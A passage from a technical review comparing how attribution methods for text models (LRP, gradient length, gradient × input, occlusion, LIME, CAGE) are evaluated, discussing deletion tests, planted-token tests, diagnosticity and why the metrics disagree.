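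One of their additional experiments does help in choosing between LRP rules. They varied how they divided relevance between the content that the model moves around and the attention weights and gates that control the movement. On film reviews, the total was 27.44 with all the relevance on content, 6.54 with all of it on the weights and gates, and 38.26 with an equal split. The all-content setting resembles CP-LRP and the equal split resembles AttnLRP, so the gap between them favours AttnLRP much more clearly than the 60 failures do.

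### When the answer is in the passage and in the model

Question answering seems to offer an easy answer key. If the model answers from a passage, the words that contain the answer should have the highest relevance. SQuAD records where each answer starts, and Jantsch and colleagues used these positions to identify the correct tokens, keeping only answers of one or two words to make the location clear. (Their scores in the table come from zeroing tokens, not from this key.)

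Such a key can be wrong if a language model learned the answer in training. One of Shilpika and colleagues' prompts states that NASA launched the Cassini probe in 1997 and then asks when the launch took place. The key would be "1997". But the model's training data may well have included the launch date. If the model's answer comes from that training rather than the prompt, a faithful heat map should highlight "Cassini" and "launched" instead, and it would be marked wrong against the key.

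Known 1000 illustrates the problem because the model has to complete its sentences with facts from memory. Jantsch and colleagues kept the sentences that the model completed correctly. If the model can recall so many facts without a passage, it can probably answer some SQuAD questions from memory too. The same objection applies to the test by Pramanik and colleagues, who expect the relevance to fall on a science passage.

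A tester could ask each question without its passage and drop the ones that the model still gets right. A stronger check would change the year in the passage to 2003 and keep the question only if the model's answer also changes to 2003, which would show that the model used the altered word. Jantsch and colleagues take neither step when preparing SQuAD. Even after these checks, relevance could correctly fall on words outside the answer, because the model also needs the words that tell it which date to copy.

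Deletion tests don't need an answer key. If the model answers from memory, removing "1997" will change little, and a method that ranks it first will rightly lose points.

### Relevance that passes through the model's own text

Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has three boxes of four apples each and eats two apples. The model first writes that there are 12 apples, then that 10 are left. The last sentence may depend directly on the 12 and the two that Tom ate, but not on the boxes. A heat map of its direct links to the prompt would then leave out the boxes, although the answer depends on them indirectly.

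Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. They use an existing attribution method to measure how strongly each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these direct influences, the total influences are

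$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ through two, and so on. In the example, suppose the first step depends equally on the two sentences about boxes. The answer depends on that step with a weight of 0.7 and on the eaten apples with a weight of 0.3. Each sentence about boxes then gets a total of 0.35, and the sentence about eating gets 0.3.

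They tested CAGE with five attribution methods, none of them LRP, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematical word problems and used the original sentences as the answer key. An original sentence counted as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times the relevance it would get if all the relevance were split equally among the original sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, coverage on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.262 to 0.437 when the underlying method replaced one sentence at a time and measured the effect.

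This measure has a serious flaw because an uninformative heat map can get a perfect score. Suppose a problem has three original sentences with two unrelated ones between them, and all five get the same relevance, 0.2. The permitted range is 0.17 to 0.5, so the heat map covers every original sentence and scores 1. The best average in the study was 0.635. CAGE may score higher partly because passing relevance through several sentences spreads it more evenly.

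The deletion results are more convincing. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of relevance and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. Adding CAGE improved the result in all 80 comparisons in their main tables, which cover the mathematical problems, multi-step questions, and a task of listing facts from the prompt. The improvement varied a lot. On the multi-step questions with Qwen-3-8B, the area under the curve for sentence replacement fell from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better), while one result on the listing task fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. Each comparison tests the same method with and without CAGE, so the results support tracing influence through intermediate steps but do not show which method measures each step best.

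CAGE also inherits the problem of stored knowledge. To work out how many apples Tom needs for a week, a model has to know that a week has seven days, which the prompt may not mention. Because the influences on each generated sentence must add up to 1, CAGE attributes the sentence entirely to the text before it, even when the model produced that step from memory.

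## Whether the tests agree with one another

Tests often rank the same attribution methods differently. The table compares the main results. In each row, 1 marks the best of the methods shown. An equals sign marks a tie, meaning a gap of at most 0.01, or one point on a scale of 100.

| Test | Model | Gradient length | Gradient × input | LRP | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | LSTM | 4 | 3 | 1= | 1= | – |
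| Deletion, least relevant first | LSTM | 4 | 3 | 1= | 1= | – |
| Mixed newsgroup posts | LSTM | 5 | 3= | 2 | 3= | 1 |
| Mixed newsgroup posts | Convolutional | 5 | 1= | 1= | 4 | 1= |
| Verb agreement | LSTM | 5 | 3 | 1= | 1= | 4 |
| Verb agreement | BERT | 1= | 3 | 1= | – | – |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Recursive ROAR, IMDB | LSTM | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
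| Recursive ROAR, IMDB | RoBERTa | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Recursive ROAR, SNLI | LSTM | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Planted ordered pair, SST-2 | LSTM | 3 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Planted ordered pair, SST-2 | BERT | 1 | 3 | – | – | 2 |

Arras and colleagues ran the deletion tests, Poerner and colleagues ran the mixed-post and LSTM agreement tests, and Bastings and colleagues ran the planted-token tests. On LSTMs, LRP means the version that gives gates no relevance, and on transformers it means the better of its two versions. Occlusion uses the class score, and the LIME column includes LIMSSE.

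LRP comes first or ties for first in every row that includes it, except for mixed posts on the LSTM. However, the ROAR and planted-token studies, where the gradient length does best, did not test LRP.

### Why the gradient length goes from last to first

The test results conflict most over the gradient length, and therefore over SA. The gradient length ranks last on LSTMs in the deletion, mixed-document and agreement tests, but first on BERT in the test with planted tokens.

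Bastings and colleagues attribute the gradient length's success on BERT to residual connections. They used the same data and test for BERT and the LSTM, so their results are good evidence that the model matters. The evidence for residual connections is weaker. Llama also has them, but the gradient length scores close to random on Llama for verb agreement. The gradient length also scored far above chance on the convolutional newsgroup network, which has a simple one-layer design. A short path from words to output might keep gradients informative without residual connections, but that would not explain the result on Llama.

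Another explanation is that some tests, such as those that delete the least relevant words first, need signed scores, while planted-token tests and recursive ROAR do not. This fits the SNLI result, where the gradient length beats gradient × input even on an LSTM, but not the planted-pair result, where the gradient length does far better on BERT than on the LSTM.

Results also depend on whether the evidence is concentrated in one word or spread over several. On the LSTM, the gradient length found nearly all single planted tokens in film reviews but only about half of the tokens in two-token rules. Its poor results on LSTMs may therefore be partly due to texts without one dominant word. On toxic comments, however, it did badly even with a single token.

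In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) complicate the story further. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: SNLI with human highlights, film reviews and tweets. They then tested each attribution method for five properties:

- agreement with human highlights
- the loss of performance when the top words are masked
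- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- whether models with similar internal activations get similar scores for the same text
- whether texts with similar activations get similar scores from the same model

The table shows the average over the five properties, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | BERT, SNLI | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | LSTM, SNLI | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, tweets |
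|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.800 | 0.583 | 0.704 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 | 0.432 | 0.481 | 0.441 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 0.820 | 0.685 | 0.693 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 0.759 | 0.233 | 0.630 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 | 0.609 | 0.589 | 0.681 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.343 | 0.225 |

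Here the gradient length does well on the LSTM too. The two versions of gradient × input combine the same products of gradient and embedding in different ways. One takes their mean, which is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks words exactly as ordinary gradient × input does. The other treats the products as a vector and takes its length, which removes their signs and nearly doubles the score on SNLI with the LSTM. The mean probably scores lower because positive and negative products cancel. Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that averaging so many values smooths out their differences, but dividing by a constant cannot change a ranking.

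Small differences in configuration can also produce contradictions. Atanasova and colleagues found the mean of the gradient almost as good as its length, whereas Bastings and colleagues found it very poor on BERT. The popular software package Captum returns the absolute value of each derivative by default. If Atanasova and colleagues averaged these absolute values, positive and negative derivatives could not cancel out, which would explain the difference. Bastings and colleagues note that Pezeshkpour and colleagues cited the Atanasova study when choosing the mean for their own planted-token test.

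No single explanation accounts for all the results. The clearest way to tell the possible explanations apart would be to run all the tests on one LSTM and one BERT model with the same settings, which none of these studies did.

### Testing the metrics with random scores

Some researchers have tested the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with an example in which four methods explain a convolutional network's output for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Word omission ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency, but they swapped places on a metric based on how many words must be removed before the network's decision changes. Integrated gradients came second and the gradient third on both metrics. The rank correlation between the two metrics is −0.8 for this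 sentence.

To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity. This is the probability that a metric $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the study paired each real explanation with random scores and assumed the real one was more faithful. It used 8,000 pairs for each combination of two models (BERT and a convolutional network) and three datasets (SST, IMDB and AG-News). The table gives the average diagnosticity in percent and the average number of model runs per explanation.

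| Metric | BERT | Convolutional | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of relevance with removal effect | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Monotonicity checks whether the probability rises as words are returned to the text in order of increasing relevance. The last metric scores only 8% because removing one word rarely changes the model's decision. When the decision stays the same, both explanations get a zero, and the tie counts as a failure. The low score therefore reflects frequent ties, not a tendency to rate random scores higher.

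Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. But in about a quarter of the pairs, even comprehensiveness did not score the real explanation above the random one. Distinguishing an attribution method from random numbers is also much easier than distinguishing LRP from integrated gradients.

Assuming that the real explanation in each pair is more faithful than the random scores adds uncertainty. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the chance that the random scores are the more faithful ones. If that chance could be as high as 10%, the error could approach 10 points, while the top three metrics are less than four points apart. Some of the real explanations also came from LIME and word omission, which remove words as the metrics do. This similarity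 may raise the metrics' diagnosticity.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the approach to explanations written in sentences. It uses models edited to control what they rely on, so it depends less on guesswork about which explanation is better. Planted tokens could serve the same purpose for word scores. Chan and colleagues suggest using a linear model, whose correct scores can be computed.

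### The way of removing words can pick the winner

Ju and colleagues show that a tester can easily change the result of a deletion test. They trained BERT on SST-2 to an accuracy of 86.4% and compared three methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures the change. Marg averages over the likely replacements that BERT predicts for a word. HEDGE repeatedly splits the text into smaller spans and scores each span with the other words replaced by padding.

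The table gives the AOPC (higher is better) for three ways of modifying the text. The first two modify the top 20% of words. The padding version, which Ju and colleagues designed to suit HEDGE, replaces the unimportant words instead.

| Method | Delete words | Replace with likely words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
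| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins when the test modifies the text in much the same way the method does. Summarising the results by the area under the curve instead of the AOPC gave the same three winners. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank methods, because no single way of modifying the text is the faithful one. That conclusion is too strong if the user has already chosen the modification. For example, someone who wants to know what happens when a moderator deletes a word has a reason to use deletion, so the first column gives the relevant ranking.

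Ju and colleagues also criticise tests that expect similar texts to receive similar scores. They built a two-stage model in which one part selects words and the other classifies the text from those words alone, so the words it uses are known. They then replaced about 10% of the words in SST-2 sentences, keeping the meaning similar and the prediction the same, and searched for the replacements that changed the selection most. For 31.8% of the sentences, some replacement led the model to select none of the words it had selected originally, even counting synonyms as matches. With 20% of the words replaced, the figure was 50.5%. A change in relevance scores between two similar sentences may therefore reflect a change in which words the model uses.

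The consistency tests of Atanasova and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they compare internal activations instead of predictions. However, they average the activations over layers and neurons, which could hide a change in how the model reaches its prediction.

### An edge detector wins

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used statistics from psychological testing to examine how reliable the metrics are. They worked with images, so their figures may not carry over to text. Their convolutional network classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They compared SA, gradient × input, SHAP, a variant of LRP called deep Taylor decomposition, and an edge detector that does not use the network. Because the network has no bias terms, gradient × input is equivalent to ordinary LRP.

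Gradient × input came top when the most relevant pixels were set to the average colour first, but last when the least relevant pixels were changed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in that second test. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Changing every pixel along an edge to one colour leaves the edge visible, so the test underestimates the importance of edges. The flat areas that an edge detector ranks lowest contain little information, so removing them has little effect.

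The other reason is that the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing pixels with negative relevance, which oppose the predicted class, could hardly raise the output. Among the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, the signed methods beat random removal. This helps explain why LRP did well in both directions on text but not on these images. The text studies removed the least relevant words from misclassified texts, where the score of the true class had room to rise.

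Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a metric ranks the methods from one image to the next. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The 0.48 was partly due to the edge detector, which nearly always came last in that test. Without it, the highest value was 0.37. The method with the best average score may therefore give a worse heat map than other methods for a particular image. This doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, since the best method may really differ between images.

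Finally, they correlated the metrics' scores across images for each method. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations over the five methods.

| Pair of metrics | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first: average colour and random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Single-pixel effects and most relevant first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
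| Single-pixel effects and least relevant first | −0.22 | −0.09 |

The second row is hard to interpret because a high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first but bad when the least relevant are removed first. If Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw scores, a positive value means that heat maps that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. The 0.77 for SHAP may then show only that the model's prediction changes easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed first. Differences between inputs can distort a deletion score just as differences between models do, and normalising the AOPC is meant to correct for both.

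### Tests that agree because they share a flaw

Some metrics agree with one another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different metrics rank attribution methods for models that read documents as both text and images. Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC and sufficiency, had strong Spearman correlations with one another. Sensitivity-$n$ correlated with these five at about 0.5 to 0.65, and two other metrics did not correlate with them at all.

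Agreement between metrics is a weak reason to trust them and drop the rest when they work alike. Suppose a classifier becomes erratic whenever the first word of a text is missing. A method that always ranks the first word highest will score well on comprehensiveness, AOPC and any other test that blanks out the top words, so these tests will agree but all be wrong. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises the problem of out-of-distribution inputs for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two metrics that did best in Chan and colleagues' study.

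Agreement between tests is more convincing when they are unlikely to fail in the same way. On LSTMs, the deletion tests and the tests on mixed newsgroup posts both favour LRP over the gradient methods. A strange response to missing words could distort only the deletion results, while a strange response to unrelated sentences could distort only the results from the mixed posts.

Disagreement between tests can also be informative. Occlusion and contextual decomposition were nearly as good as LRP at finding supporting words in film reviews, but both failed on subtraction. The deletion test alone would not have revealed their weakness in handling the order of inputs.

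### Two methods can disagree without either being wrong

Disagreement between attribution methods is not evidence against any particular one. Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. In one sentence, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and a middling score from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model relies on names could not tell from these scores whether it does.

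At least three of the four results may be compatible. If "eastwood" counted strongly against the predicted class, an unsigned method should rank it first and a signed method last. The integrated gradients result is harder to reconcile with the others, but that method measures something different because it compares the text with a baseline.

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow from it, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They say that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers, and they propose a checklist for reporting these choices. But a method can be wrong once a user fixes the question. For example, if the question is how far the class score falls when "eastwood" is blanked out,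 occlusion gives the answer by definition.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that established criteria can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion can determine which one is judged better. Suppose that removing "orbit" lowers a class score by 3, removing "launch" lowers it by 1, and the effects add up. One explanation gives the words relevances of 30 and 10, and another gives them 1.9 and 2.1. A deletion test, which removes the most relevant words first, ranks the first explanation higher because it puts "orbit" ahead of "launch". Infidelity, the average squared error in predicting the effect of each removal, is 405 for the first explanation and 1.21 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. The first explanation is better for finding the most important word, even though the second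 predicts the effect of an edit more accurately.

### One test for the purpose, or several

This suggests choosing a test according to what the scores are for, as Bastings and colleagues argue. They note that earlier studies used many different stand-ins for the correct scores and reached conflicting recommendations. They make a narrow recommendation of their own, which is to use the gradient length to find out whether a simple combination of tokens decides a BERT model's output.

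Other purposes need other tests. A tester who wants to find words that oppose a class can delete the lowest-scored words from misclassified texts. Methods with unsigned scores do poorly on this test, which is fair here because they can't show that a word opposes a class. Normalised AOPC is safer than the raw score for comparing how well a method explains two models. If the scores will be used to predict the effects of edits, infidelity is more suitable than any test that uses only the ranking of the words.

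The risk is that researchers choose the purpose after seeing the results. Ju and colleagues' experiment shows that each of three methods can win if its supporters choose the test. A narrow test can also make users too confident in a method. Bastings and colleagues warn that other kinds of shortcut might produce different rankings, and a user looking for an unknown shortcut cannot know which kind to plant.

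Tomsett and colleagues therefore advise developers to use several metrics and investigate why they differ. They also want anyone who proposes a metric to compare it with existing ones and look for ways it can be fooled, as happened with the edge detector.

Reporting the result of each test separately, instead of averaging them, would let readers ignore the properties that don't matter for their task. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on film reviews, random scores average 0.517, ahead of gradient × input at 0.432 and occlusion at 0.323. One of the averaged properties is agreement with human highlights, which does not measure faithfulness. Another, predicting the model's confidence, favours LIME, occlusion and SHAP, because these methods derive their scores from changes in the model's output.

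The two approaches are compatible if the tester first decides on the purpose and then chooses tests with different weaknesses. For example, someone looking for shortcuts in a BERT classifier could plant pairs of ordinary words and also run a deletion test on a version trained with masked text. If a method finds the planted words but does badly in the deletion test, the planted words may have been too easy to find, and the tester can repeat the experiment with weaker ones.
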